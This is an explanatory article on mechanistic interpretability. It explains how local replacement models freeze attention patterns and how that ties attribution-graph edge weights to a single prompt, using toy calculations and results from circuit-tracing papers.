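# Frozen attention patterns in local replacement models and why their explanations hold for one prompt

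## What a local replacement model copies from the original run

A local replacement model is a modified version of a language model, built for one prompt. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to reverse-engineer neural networks into parts a person can understand, use it to trace how the prompt led to an output. They replace some of the model's internal units with units that are easier to label, and copy other quantities unchanged from a recorded run of the original model. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic introduced the method in *Circuit Tracing* (2025), along with the attribution graph, a diagram of how the new units affect one another. The copied quantities include the attention patterns, which are the numbers that govern how information moves between positions in the text. Because these numbers are copied, the graph doesn't show how the original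 model computed them.

### The parts of a transformer

A transformer, the usual kind of language model, splits its input into text tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. It first turns each token into a vector, called its embedding. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes everything after that as a series of additions. Each position in the text has a residual stream, the sum of its embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. A layer applies a linear map to the stream to get its input, computes a result, and adds that result to the stream. After the last layer, the model compares the stream at the final position with a vector for each token in its vocabulary. This gives every possible next token a number, called its logit, and higher logits mean higher probabilities.

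A multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layer works on one position at a time. It multiplies the position's vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each of the resulting numbers, called neurons, and multiplies by a second matrix. Only the attention layers move information between positions. Each has several attention heads that run in parallel and independently add their outputs to the residual stream.

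What a head adds at position *i* depends on how much weight it gives to each position up to *i*, and on what it copies from there. The weights start out as attention scores. The head multiplies the stream at position *i* by a learned matrix $W_Q$ to get a query, and the stream at each position *j* by another matrix $W_K$ to get a key. The attention score is the dot product of the two:

$$s_{ij} = (W_Q x_i)\cdot(W_K x_j) = x_i^T W_Q^T W_K x_j$$

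Most implementations also divide by a constant. A function called softmax then turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{k \le i} e^{s_{ik}}}$$

The full set of these weights is the attention pattern. Scores of 3, 1 and 0 for three positions, for instance, become weights of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. If the first score rises to 5, the weights become about 0.98, 0.02 and 0.01, so a change in one score shifts the weight on every position. With the pattern in hand, the head's output at position *i* is

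$$h_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$$

where $W_V$ and $W_O$ are two more learned matrices. Elhage and colleagues call the part that runs through $W_Q$ and $W_K$ the QK circuit, and the part that runs through $W_V$ and $W_O$ the OV circuit. The QK circuit determines where the head attends, and the OV circuit determines what it copies from the attended position. Anyone who holds the pattern $A$ constant is left with a linear function of the stream, because all of a head's nonlinearity sits in the way it forms its pattern.

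### Features and transcoders

Neurons make poor units of explanation because a single neuron often responds to many unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is that models represent more concepts than they have neurons, so they spread each concept across many neurons. To find better units, researchers use dictionary methods, which train a second, much wider network on the model's activations, with a penalty that keeps most of its units at zero on any given text. Researchers call these units features and label each one by looking at the texts on which it is most active and the output words it promotes. They can mislabel features even in arithmetic, where the right answer is easy to check. One feature represents adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9, but Ameisen and colleagues at first thought it represented sums ending in 5.

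A transcoder is a dictionary method for MLP layers. The better-known sparse autoencoder reconstructs the same activations that it takes in, so it describes what a model represents at one place. A transcoder takes an MLP's input and predicts the MLP's output, which means it can stand in for the computation itself. For an input $h$ it computes

$$z = f(W_{enc}h + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{y} = W_{dec}z + b_{dec}$$

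where $z$ holds the feature activations, $\hat{y}$ is the predicted output, and $f$ is a function such as ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. Each feature has its own column in $W_{dec}$, and that column is the direction the feature adds to the stream when it is active. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, trained transcoders on models of 120 million to 1.4 billion parameters and used them to follow circuits through MLP layers. The circuits they found factor into a term that depends on the input and a term that does not.

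Ameisen and colleagues used a variant, the cross-layer transcoder. Its features take their input at one layer but contribute to the predicted MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones, with a separate output vector for each:

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

Here $a^{\ell'}$ holds the feature activations at layer $\ell'$. Models often amplify the same piece of information over many layers. Per-layer transcoders represent this as a long chain of near-identical features, while a cross-layer transcoder may need only one. This makes the graphs much shorter, but Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that the replacement model then has a different causal structure from the original model. Their largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per text token, and a normalized reconstruction error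 of about 11.5%.

### The full replacement model

A good enough transcoder could replace the MLPs entirely. Ameisen and colleagues use the term "replacement model" for a model in which the transcoder's predictions replace every MLP output and attention runs as usual. The attention heads compute new queries, keys and patterns from the altered residual stream, so an error in an early layer disturbs the inputs to later layers, including their QK circuits, and the errors can compound.

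In March 2025, the largest replacement model for the 18-layer model had the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of the test prompts. To make the test harder, Ameisen and colleagues took short passages from the Pile, an open collection of training text, and kept only those where the original model was right but less than 80% confident. The figure is therefore not a rate for ordinary text, although *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, still cites it as the measure of how well full replacement works.

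*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) distinguishes reconstruction, which is how closely a transcoder's output approximates the MLP's, from replacement, which is how closely the whole substituted model approximates the original. It measures replacement by agreement on the top next token and by KL divergence, which quantifies how far one probability distribution is from another. The paper prioritizes replacement, arguing that a replacement model should be able to explain the behaviour on its own and should respond to perturbations as the original does. By that standard, a replacement model that agrees with the original on the top next token for half the prompts is still far from matching it.

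### Building the local replacement model

The local replacement model closes the gap on a single prompt, with the help of numbers from the original run. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, used it on the openly available Qwen-3 models, with per-layer transcoders of 163,840 features each. Their construction amounts to four steps:

1. Run the original model on the prompt and record its MLP outputs, its attention patterns and its normalization denominators.
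2. Put a transcoder in the place of each MLP.
3. At every layer and position, add an error term equal to the MLP's real output minus the transcoder's prediction.
4. Treat the recorded attention patterns and normalization denominators as constants, so that nothing else in the model can change them.

The denominators come from a rescaling that transformers apply to the stream before a layer uses it. In the classic version, the model subtracts the mean of the vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. Subtracting the mean is linear, but dividing by a quantity that depends on the vector is not, so only the denominator needs copying. In *DifFRACT* (2026), which applies the method to the image generator FLUX.1, the local model recomputes the mean and freezes the denominator. The local model's outputs match the original's up to floating-point rounding error.

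The error terms, rather than the copied attention patterns, make the local replacement model match the original run exactly. With them in place, the residual stream at every layer is identical to the original's, so QK circuits left running would compute the same patterns that the researcher copies. Freezing attention therefore changes no activation or output on the unaltered prompt. It does stop the patterns from depending on the residual stream, so a change to the stream that would alter them in the original model leaves them fixed in the local replacement model.

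In exchange, the input to any feature becomes a linear function of earlier activations, meaning a weighted sum plus constants. This works because the softmax and the normalization no longer vary, and the transcoder features bypass the nonlinear part of each MLP. The only remaining nonlinearity is inside each feature, and it determines whether the feature is active for a given input and how strongly.

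The local replacement model's exact match with the original run is weak evidence that the transcoder is good. A transcoder that predicted nothing would also produce an exact match, because the error terms would supply the whole MLP output. Ameisen and colleagues write that agreement in activations and outputs does not guarantee agreement in mechanism. They compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function around one point and diverges from it further away. The error terms, attention patterns and normalization denominators all come from one run, and a different prompt would need new ones.

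### The attribution graph

An attribution graph shows the local replacement model's computation as nodes and weighted arrows. Ameisen and colleagues introduce it with the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the 18-layer model completes with "DAG". The organisation is fictional, so the model is unlikely to be recalling a known acronym. The tokenizer marks capitals with a separate caps-lock token, and "DAG" is a single text token, so there is only one prediction to explain.

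The graph has four types of node: embedding nodes represent the prompt's text tokens, feature nodes represent the features active at each position, error nodes represent the error terms, and output nodes represent the most likely next tokens. By default, the open-source tool *circuit-tracer*, by Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), includes enough output nodes to cover 95% of the probability, up to ten. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so they influence the rest of the graph, but the graph doesn't explain what produces them.

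An edge represents the direct effect of one node on another. For a source feature *s* and a target *t*, its weight is $a_s\,w_{s\to t}$, the source's activation multiplied by the strength of its connection to *t* in the local replacement model. That connection includes every linear route between them, and the copied attention weights scale the routes that pass through attention heads. The weights of the edges into a feature sum to its input. Effects that pass through other features appear as paths of several edges.

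In the acronym graph, the main paths start at "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Three features are active on "Digital", each responding to the word in different cases and contexts. All three have positive edges to the same later nodes, and Ameisen and colleagues grouped them by hand into a supernode. The features for each word promote features for writing its initial in the correct slot, such as "say D_" or "say _A". These promote features for longer pieces of the answer, up to "say DAG", and then the output. An edge from a word to its initial crosses between positions, so it represents OV circuits. Heads copy information from the word to the end of the prompt, where MLPs amplify it. Features for being inside an acronym, and for being at an N that begins one, also have positive edges to the output.

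The complete graph is far too large to inspect. Even short prompts can produce millions of edges, so a pruning algorithm keeps the nodes with the most influence on the output. It takes the absolute value of every edge and rescales the edges into each node so that they sum to one. If $M$ is the resulting matrix, the total influence of each node on each other node, over paths of every length, is

$$M + M^2 + M^3 + \dots = (I - M)^{-1} - I$$

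The pruning algorithm keeps the nodes that together account for about 80% of the influence on the output, and then the edges that account for about 98% of what remains. Ameisen and colleagues chose these thresholds by hand and call them arbitrary. Pruning typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500, which is often still hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. The researchers simplified the pruned graph further to draw the diagram of the acronym prompt.

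The word "National" has almost no influence on "DAG" in this graph. Ameisen and colleagues hypothesize that it contributes mainly by influencing attention patterns. That seems plausible, since the model has to start with the second word of the name, and a match between "National" and the N already written could help direct the attention heads to the right place. But "National" may also matter very little once its initial has been written. The graph can't distinguish these possibilities because no edge runs through a QK circuit and the influence measure counts only paths along edges. A feature that acted purely by redirecting attention would therefore score close to zero and be pruned.

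Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that their graphs show what information flows from one position to another, but not why the model moved it. They write in a note that "our model ignores the 'QK-circuits' but captures the 'OV-circuits'."

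## How a frozen pattern enters every edge weight

The copied attention patterns scale the edges of an attribution graph, although nothing in the graph produces them. A toy head with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose a source feature has an activation of 2 at an early position in the text, and a target feature takes its input at a later position. One attention head connects the two positions. If the source had an activation of 1 and the head gave all its attention to the source's position, the target would receive an input of 1.5. On this prompt the head gives that position a weight of 0.88, so the edge from source to target is

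$$2 \times 1.5 \times 0.88 = 2.64$$

The 1.5 follows from the trained weights of the model and the transcoder, so it is the same on every prompt. The 2 and the 0.88 come from one recorded run. Edges in real graphs are computed from the same kinds of numbers, but they usually sum over many paths from source to target instead of one.

### From activation to edge weight

Call the source's column of $W_{dec}$ its decoder, $d_s$, and the target's row of $W_{enc}$ its encoder, $e_t$. Before its nonlinearity, the target's input at position *i* is

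$$h_t = e_t^T x_i + b_t$$

where $x_i$ is the stream at that position and $b_t$ is a constant. The source adds the vector $a_s d_s$ to the stream at its own position *j*, one or more layers earlier. The edge weight depends on how much of that vector reaches position *i* by the target's layer, and in what form.

A Jacobian, which is a matrix of rates of change, gives the answer. This one records how the stream at position *i* and the target's layer changes when the stream at position *j* and the source's layer changes. To keep those rates constant, Ameisen and colleagues compute the Jacobian with a stop-gradient on the attention patterns, the normalization denominators and the MLP outputs. A stop-gradient is an instruction to the software to treat a quantity as a constant when it takes derivatives. What remains is linear, and the edge weight is a product:

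$$a_s\,w_{s\to t} = a_s\; e_t^T J\, d_s$$

For the toy head, $e_t^T J\, d_s$ is 0.88 × 1.5 = 1.32 and $a_s$ is 2. A cross-layer feature adds a different vector at each layer it writes to, so its connection to the target is a sum over the layers from its own, $\ell_s$, up to the one before the target's, $\ell_t$:

$$w_{s\to t} = \sum_{\ell=\ell_s}^{\ell_t-1} e_t^T J_{\ell}\, d_s^{\,\ell}$$

With per-layer transcoders, the sum has only one term. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses this simpler form and describes the resulting model as linear around the given input.

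The explanation still includes the MLPs despite the stop-gradient on their outputs. When the source affects the target through an MLP, the graph represents that effect as a path through another transcoder feature, with one edge into the feature and another out of it. The graph has no such path for effects that pass through the QK circuit.

Researchers don't need to write out $J$. They run one backward pass, the procedure that computes gradients during training, from a target node to get the weights of all the edges into it. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026), a circuit analysis, calls the direct effects it recovers this way exact. They are exact for the linearized model but not for the original, where the attention pattern could also change.

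### Every route through the heads

The Jacobian combines all the linear routes between two points in the model. At each layer, information can stay where it is in the residual stream, which corresponds to multiplying by the identity matrix. Or a head *h* can move it from position *c* to position *c′*, which corresponds to multiplying by

$$A^{h}_{c'c}\, W_O^h W_V^h$$

that is, the attention weight times the head's OV matrix. Ameisen and colleagues write the whole Jacobian as a sum over paths, where each path contributes the product of its steps.

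Suppose two attention layers with one head each lie between the source and the target, and write $\mathrm{OV}_h$ for $W_O^h W_V^h$. If the source and target are at different positions, the Jacobian is

$$J = A^{1}_{ij}\,\mathrm{OV}_1 + A^{2}_{ij}\,\mathrm{OV}_2 + \sum_{k} A^{2}_{ik}A^{1}_{kj}\;\mathrm{OV}_2\,\mathrm{OV}_1$$

Either head can move the information from *j* to *i* on its own, or head 1 can move it to some position *k* and head 2 can move it from there to *i*. A route that uses only the residual stream stays at position *j*, so it contributes nothing to the edge. Attention weights multiply along a route, so two heads in sequence, each with a weight of 0.5, pass on a quarter of the signal. Long routes are therefore especially sensitive to the pattern.

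*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen et al., 2025) points out that the number of routes between two features grows exponentially with the number of layers between them. If there are five layers in between, and a route can take any of 12 heads or the residual step at each one, there are 13⁵, or about 371,000, possible sequences, before counting the positions each sequence might pass through. A backward pass adds up the routes without listing them, so the edge is a single number with no record of which heads contributed. An edge of 2.64 could come from one head, or it could be the sum of 3.64 from one head and −1.00 from another.

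*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) measures an attention component's share of an edge by computing the Jacobian again with that component blocked and taking the difference. The paper uses this method to compare GPT-2 with a version trained further to make its attention sparse. To account for 90% of the attribution, the sparse version needed 3.4 times fewer heads and 16.1 times fewer pairs of query and key positions. These shares show which heads contribute to an edge, but each head's share is still calculated from its attention weight on the prompt, and the calculation doesn't explain that weight.

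### The fixed part and the part that attention scales

Ameisen and colleagues split each edge into a residual-direct part, which stays in the residual stream all the way, and an attention-direct part, which passes through at least one head:

$$a_s\,w_{s\to t} = a_s V_{st} + a_s \sum_{p} \alpha_p V^{p}_{st}$$

The first term is the residual-direct part. Its virtual weight $V_{st}$ is the dot product of the target's encoder with the source's decoder (or with the sum of its decoders up to the target's layer, for a cross-layer feature). The second term, the attention-direct part, is a sum over paths *p* that use attention heads. Each path has its own virtual weight $V^p_{st}$, which also includes the OV matrices along the path. The factor $\alpha_p$ is the product of the attention weights along that path. All the virtual weights are fixed once training ends. On a new prompt, the residual-direct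 part changes only with the source's activation, while the attention-direct part also changes with every $\alpha_p$.

Edges between different positions are entirely attention-direct. Edges within a position can have both parts, because a head can attend to the position it is writing to.

Dunefsky and colleagues designed their method around this kind of fixed connection. They give the example of an experiment on one input in which a feature for Polish surnames activates a later feature. The experiment doesn't show whether English surnames would also activate the later feature, or whether the Polish-surname feature can be active without it. The usual gradient methods have the same problem when they pass through an MLP, since the MLP's derivative changes with the input. A transcoder removes that source of variation because the virtual weight between two features is the same on every input. For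 paths through attention, Dunefsky and colleagues still multiply by the head's attention weight on the prompt.

Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, conclude from the fixed weights that if a feature's main contributor is active again on a different input, the feature can largely be expected to be active too, unless other features now suppress it. This is reasonable if the two features are at the same position. If they are at different positions, the head also has to attend to the same place again, so Ge and colleagues describe their graph as linear only under fixed attention scores.

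### Two prompts with the same source activation

To see how much the attention weight can matter, consider where the toy head's 0.88 comes from. A query feature is active at the target's position with an activation of 2. The query and key matrices give this feature and the source feature an interaction strength of 0.5, so the score on the source's position is 0.5 × 2 × 2 = 2. The head can attend to only one other position, a rival with a score of 0. The softmax then gives the source's position a weight of

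$$\frac{e^2}{e^2+e^0} \approx 0.88$$

On a second prompt the source feature again has an activation of 2, but a different query feature is active and matches something at the rival position. The scores are now 0 for the source and 2 for the rival. The attention weight on the source falls to 0.12, and the edge weight falls to 2 × 1.5 × 0.12 = 0.36.

| | Source activation | Score on source | Score on rival | Attention weight on source | Input to target from source |
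|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First prompt | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.88 | 2.64 |
| Second prompt | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0.12 | 0.36 |
| First prompt, query feature removed | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.50 |

The source is equally active on both prompts and its OV virtual weight is 1.5 on both, but the edge is more than seven times as large on the first prompt as on the second. From the first graph alone, a reader would expect the source to drive the target strongly whenever it was active, but on the second prompt it has little effect.

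Ge and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 Small, in a feature that is active inside square brackets. An earlier feature for the opening bracket supplies most of its input, and on average 84% of that contribution passes through a single head. The head attends strongly to the opening bracket just after it appears, then less and less as the text continues, and the bracket's contribution to the in-bracket feature shrinks accordingly. The OV circuit is the same at every token, so Ge and colleagues attribute the decline to the attention weight.

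### A cause with no edge

The table's last row involves the query feature. Suppose this feature has no effect on the target through the residual stream, so its virtual weight to the target is zero. It also has no OV route to the target, because it is at the target's position and the toy head takes information only from the two earlier positions. The query feature therefore has no edge to the target in the attribution graph for the first prompt.

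If we remove the query feature and let the head recompute its pattern, both scores are 0, the head splits its attention evenly, and the target's input from the source falls from 2.64 to 1.50. The query feature was therefore responsible for 1.14 of that input, or 43%. The local replacement model holds the pattern constant, so removing the feature there would leave the input at 2.64.

In the toy head, an edge for the query feature based on the derivative through the softmax would understate the feature's effect. The target's input is $3/(1+e^{-q})$, where *q* is the query feature's activation. The slope at *q* = 2 is about 0.315, so the edge would be 2 × 0.315 = 0.63, a little more than half the effect of removing the feature. Adding this edge would also break the rule that the edges into a feature sum to its input, since the total would be 2.64 + 0.63 = 3.27 and the input is 2.64. Dunefsky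 and colleagues hold attention fixed because of this nonlinearity, a practice they credit to Elhage and colleagues. They accept that it prevents them from seeing how features contribute to attention patterns.

The toy head therefore has two separate problems, and solving one does not solve the other. First, the graph leaves out a cause, because the query feature made the head attend to the source but has no edge. Second, the edge weight of 2.64 is tied to one prompt, because the same source with the same activation gives 0.36 on another. If a researcher discovered that the query and source features together produce the score of 2, that would supply the missing cause on the first prompt, but the edge weights on the two prompts would still be 2.64 and 0.36. Averaging edges over many prompts would give a number that depends less on any single prompt, but it would not explain why the head attends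 to a particular position.

### What else ties a graph to its prompt

Even with no attention heads in the model, an attribution graph would still depend on its prompt in several ways. The source's activation multiplies every edge, and the normalization denominators also scale edges wherever a component takes its input from the normalized stream. Dunefsky and colleagues trained their transcoders on normalized inputs, so they multiply even same-position connections by a scaling constant, which they estimate from the size of the activations before and after normalization. They cite earlier results suggesting that it is reasonable to treat normalization as a constant scaling, but the constant still comes from the prompt. If unrelated words in a new prompt doubled the denominator at the target, a same-position edge would halve with no change in either feature's weights.

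Error terms are harder to carry over to a new prompt because no feature describes them, and they can account for much of the influence on the output. For the sentence "Examiner interviews are available via", which the 18-layer model completes with "telephone", Ameisen and colleagues report a replacement score of 0.61. This means that 61% of the influence on the output traces back to the prompt's text tokens, and the other 39% starts at error nodes. With per-layer transcoders, the score was only 0.37. They also tried a request for malware written in scrambled capitals, which Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled text were error nodes, so they couldn't trace where the features related to refusal came from. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, reports that in a related method, removing the error nodes from the residual stream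 severely disrupts the model. Researchers therefore can't leave the errors out, and they can't tell what the errors would be on a new prompt without running it.

The nodes also change, because a feature is active and gets a node only if its input passes a threshold. If the toy target had a threshold of 1 and no other inputs, it would be active on the first prompt, where its input is 2.64, and inactive on the second, where its input is 0.36. The second graph would have no target node. A change in one attention weight can therefore remove a feature from the graph, along with everything it would have activated.

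Ameisen and colleagues give two examples of how this affects real graphs. They took twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during" and found no feature active on all of them, so twelve graphs that end in the same word may reach it through different nodes. In the other example, features for well-known people suppress "can't answer" features. When the question is about Michael Jordan, the "can't answer" features are inactive and the graph omits them, although their inactivity helps explain why the model answers. To find them, the researchers had to compare prompts about Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin". The virtual weights of these features exist on every prompt, but a graph of one prompt doesn't show which inactive features to look for.

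Pruning also makes the graph depend on the prompt, because it keeps or drops nodes and edges according to quantities computed on that prompt. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* discards every edge whose size falls below a fixed cutoff. With a cutoff of 0.5, the toy edge would appear in the first prompt's graph and be missing from the second's, even if the target stayed active. When the cutoff is a share of total influence, an edge with the same weight can survive on one prompt and be dropped on another where other inputs are larger. Pruning settings also differ between studies. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* considers at most 4,096 feature nodes and keeps 95% of the edge influence, while Hanna and Ameisen consider up to 7,500 and keep 98%.

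The pruning threshold noticeably changes the graph even for a single prompt. For another invented acronym, Ameisen and colleagues obtained 236 nodes with a threshold of 95%, 55 with their default of 80%, and 27 with 70%. Their completeness score, which measures how much of the input to important nodes comes from features rather than errors, fell from 0.87 to 0.70 to 0.58. A feature's absence from a pruned graph is therefore weak evidence that it played no part, and comparisons between prompts need to use the same settings.

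A graph also depends on which output it explains. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) built graphs for the next token and for a probe's score on the same prompts. A probe is a simple classifier that detects a concept, such as toxicity, in the model's activations. The two sets of graphs shared some features, but each had many of its own. Removing the features that appeared only in the next-token graphs changed the generated token in 92% to 100% of cases but barely changed the probe's score. A next-token graph could therefore leave out much of how the model recognizes toxic text, even with the right prompt.

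A graph has an even narrower scope in image generators, which produce an image over several passes through the network. *DifFRACT* builds local replacement models at individual steps of that process, so the copied quantities belong to one step in the generation of one image.

### What would remain if attention had an explanation

Imagine that a researcher fully understood the toy head's QK circuit. The attention weight would no longer be an unexplained 0.88. Writing $a_q$ for the query feature's activation and $r_k$ for the score on each rival position *k*, the edge would be

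$$1.5\,a_s \cdot \frac{e^{0.5\,a_q a_s}}{e^{0.5\,a_q a_s} + \sum_k e^{r_k}}$$

Only the 1.5 and the 0.5 are the same on every prompt. The activations and the rivals' scores have to come from the prompt being studied. The source's activation now appears in the score, so changing it would also shift the head's attention. The formula is an improvement because it gives the right edge on any prompt for which these quantities are known, but 2.64 is still not a general fact about the two features.

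Competing positions alone can change the edge a great deal. If the source and query features stay exactly as they are on the first prompt, the source still scores 2 for the same reason, but a longer prompt can add positions that score 0. With ten such positions instead of one, the weight on the source drops to 0.42 and the edge to 1.27. With a hundred, the edge is only 0.21.

Kamath and colleagues did the first part of this work on Claude 3.5 Haiku. They break each attention score into contributions from pairs of query-side and key-side features, plus bias and error terms. They acknowledge that this doesn't directly explain the pattern, which depends on how large each score is relative to the scores at other positions, and they have no automatic way to find which of those other scores matter. To connect the scores to the graph, they compute how much each head contributes to each edge, and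 that calculation still multiplies by the attention weight observed on the prompt.

Their version also made another part of the graph more dependent on the prompt. They placed sparse autoencoder features at every layer so that an edge could pass through only one attention layer, which avoided the exponential number of routes through the heads. These features replaced the transcoders, which had kept the connections through MLPs linear. Kamath and colleagues warn that attributions through the MLPs may be uninterpretable, or "highly 'local' to the specific input prompt".

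## The view that freezing attention is a sound first step

The researchers who developed frozen attention agree that the patterns need an explanation. They argue that a transformer is easier to understand in two steps. The first is to take the attention patterns as given and work out what the model does with them, and the second is to work out why the model attended where it did. A graph with frozen attention comes from the first step.

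### Where the practice came from

Elhage and colleagues introduced attention freezing in 2021, while studying small transformers with attention layers but no MLPs. They asked whether it was principled to study the QK and OV circuits separately, and answered with a thought experiment. They imagined running a one-layer model once to record each head's attention pattern, then running it again on the same text with the recorded patterns in place of the computed ones. In the second run, the logits are a linear function of the input tokens.

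The separation between the QK and OV circuits explains some odd behaviour in these models. If a head makes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely, it must also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. The QK circuit lets "in" and "at" attend to "keep", and the OV circuit then promotes both "mind" and "bay", whichever word is attending.

The second step is straightforward in a one-layer model. If we ignore position, an attention score depends only on the attending token and the token it attends to, so the QK circuit is a table with one score for each pair of tokens. For a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, the table has about 2.5 billion entries, but a researcher can look up any of them.

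In a two-layer model, what the first-layer heads write can affect where the second-layer heads attend. Elhage and colleagues used frozen patterns to measure a different effect, in which information passes through the OV circuits of two heads in a row. This effect contributed little, but they stressed that the measurement didn't show how heads affect each other's patterns. That influence on patterns turned out to be crucial for induction, in which the model finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. They explained it by expanding the QK circuit, so the paper that introduced freezing also took the second step of explaining the patterns, in a two-layer model.

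MLPs prevented the method from extending to ordinary transformers. With attention frozen, the input to a neuron in the first MLP layer is linear in the tokens, but the neuron's output isn't. Transcoders removed that obstacle in 2024.

Dunefsky and colleagues showed how much the first step could achieve by itself. In blind case studies, they tried to work out what features in GPT-2 Small respond to without reading the prompts that activate them. They traced one feature's circuit back to a semicolon feature at the same position and, through attention heads, to features for surnames, years and an opening parenthesis at earlier positions. They guessed that the feature responds to semicolons in parenthetical citations, and a second prompt supported the guess. When they then looked at the text, the top examples included "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)". They didn't need to explain why the heads attended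 to the surname or the year. To explain the attention patterns, they suggested extending transcoders to approximate the attention softmax.

Ge and colleagues attempted both steps. They trace an output back through OV circuits and transcoders, select the heads that mattered, and then trace those heads' attention scores to pairs of features. If the features in a pair themselves depend on attention, they repeat the second step. In one example, a sentence mentions "WebM" twice, and GPT-2 Small has to predict the second "M". The first step showed that a feature promoting single capital letters got most of its input from features on the earlier "M", mainly through one head. One of these features supplied 35% of the activation, and seven others another 33%. Postponing the question about attention lost nothing in this example, because the second step showed why the head attended there. A feature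 for "Web" at the current position matched a feature on the earlier "M" that represents having "Web" just before it, and they traced this second feature to another head, which attends to the previous token.

In March 2025, Ameisen and colleagues called freezing "a standard approach". They describe the same two steps and note that the 2021 method for studying QK circuits can still be used for the second. The graphs in their paper cover the first step.

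### The arguments for starting there

The main argument for freezing attention is about attribution, which means dividing an outcome among its causes. When causes multiply each other, there may be no natural way to divide the outcome. In the toy head from the previous section, the query and source features together produced an attention score of 2. Removing either one would reduce the score to zero, so each could be credited with all of it. Freezing the pattern avoids this problem because the contributions then add. Ameisen and colleagues say that this makes attribution well defined and principled.

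Linearity also makes circuits easier to evaluate. Ge and colleagues prove that in any part of their graph, the activation of the final node equals the sum of the contributions from the graph's starting nodes. They can therefore calculate, without altering the model, how much of an output a circuit accounts for. This is useful because when researchers remove a component, others sometimes compensate, making the removed component look less important than it was.

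An alternative is to let gradients flow through the softmax, so that features that direct attention also get edges. As the toy head showed, such an edge understates the feature's effect. Elhage and colleagues warned that the edge could be very small when a head puts nearly all its attention on one position, because a small change in the score then barely changes the pattern. If the toy head's query feature had an activation of 6 instead of 2, its edge would be only 0.04, but removing the feature would reduce the target's input by 1.49.

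Explaining attention also takes more computation. If a head in the 18-layer model can draw on all 88 features active on an average text token, a single attention score has 88 × 88 = 7,744 terms, one for each pair of a query-side and a key-side feature. A 20-token prompt has 210 scores per head, or about 1.6 million pairs. By contrast, the computation for an ordinary attribution graph grows in proportion to the number of active features. Ameisen and colleagues call the growth in pairs a "quadratic explosion". They also doubt that single heads are the right thing to study, because if the model spreads one behaviour across several heads, each head's QK circuit might be misleading.

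A separate reason to work on one prompt at a time is what Ameisen and colleagues call interference. Millions of features share the residual stream, so a feature can have large virtual weights to others that are never active alongside it. When the researchers ranked the virtual weights of a feature for saying the name of a game, many of the strongest connections were hard to interpret or had no clear relation to games. On a single prompt, inactive features contribute nothing, so most of these connections drop out. This is a reason to accept a local graph, but not to leave attention unexplained.

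### A behaviour that doesn't seem to turn on attention

Even if all of that is right, a graph without QK circuits is useful only when the interesting part of the computation happens outside those circuits. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", which the 18-layer model completes with "basketball" at 65% confidence.

The graph has two main paths. One starts at "plays" and "sport" and goes through general sports features, which promote basketball, football and other sports. The other starts at features for Michael Jordan and other celebrities and goes through basketball-related features, which determine the sport by promoting "basketball" and suppressing "football". Some features, including those for Michael Jordan, also have direct edges to the output that pass only through OV circuits.

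Here too, attention has to move information about Jordan to the end of the prompt, and the graph doesn't explain why any head attended to his name. But the prompt mentions only one person, so a reader who wants to know where "basketball" came from still gets a reasonable answer. In this sense, the behaviour doesn't depend on where the model attends.

The part of the graph that recognizes the name is less tidy. Ameisen and colleagues describe a complex set of mechanisms at "Jordan" and group very different features into one supernode, including features for "Michael", features for other celebrities, and one that is more active on the word "synergy" than on Michael Jordan. They tested the two-path structure by suppressing groups of features. Suppressing either the "sport" group or the "Michael Jordan" group had a large effect on the output and a smaller effect on the other group, as the graph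 predicted. They held the attention patterns fixed in these experiments as well, so the results support the two paths but can't show that attention was unimportant.

### What the method's authors claim for it

Ameisen and colleagues write that the long-term aim is "globally interpretable units connected by interpretable edges which are globally valid", and that their own work falls short because it offers only a "locally valid" graph. A globally valid edge would hold on every prompt, like the weight between two neurons in the image-recognition networks where this kind of circuit research began. They place their work close to that of Dunefsky and colleagues and Ge and colleagues, whose graphs also depend on prompt-specific quantities such as attention patterns, which limits how far the graphs generalize.

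Ameisen and colleagues don't expect the second step, explaining attention, to close this gap by itself. One way to get global edges would be to calculate the virtual weights between features through every attention head. But they point out that these weights would be useful only to someone who understood how heads choose where to attend, and would still miss effects that pass through several heads in sequence.

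### Vision-language models and image generators

Researchers continued to freeze attention when they extended circuit tracing beyond text. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) freezes it in Gemma-3-4B, an open Google model that takes both images and text. The paper again justifies this by linearity, which gives what it calls a complete additive explanation of each node's input.

The paper does use attention patterns for another purpose, which is to help people interpret features that are active on image tokens. These features are hard to label because an image token isn't a readable word. The researchers combine the patterns from the later layers of the vision encoder, the part of the model that processes the image first, into heat maps that show which regions of the image the encoder attended to. The heat maps don't explain why it attended to those regions.

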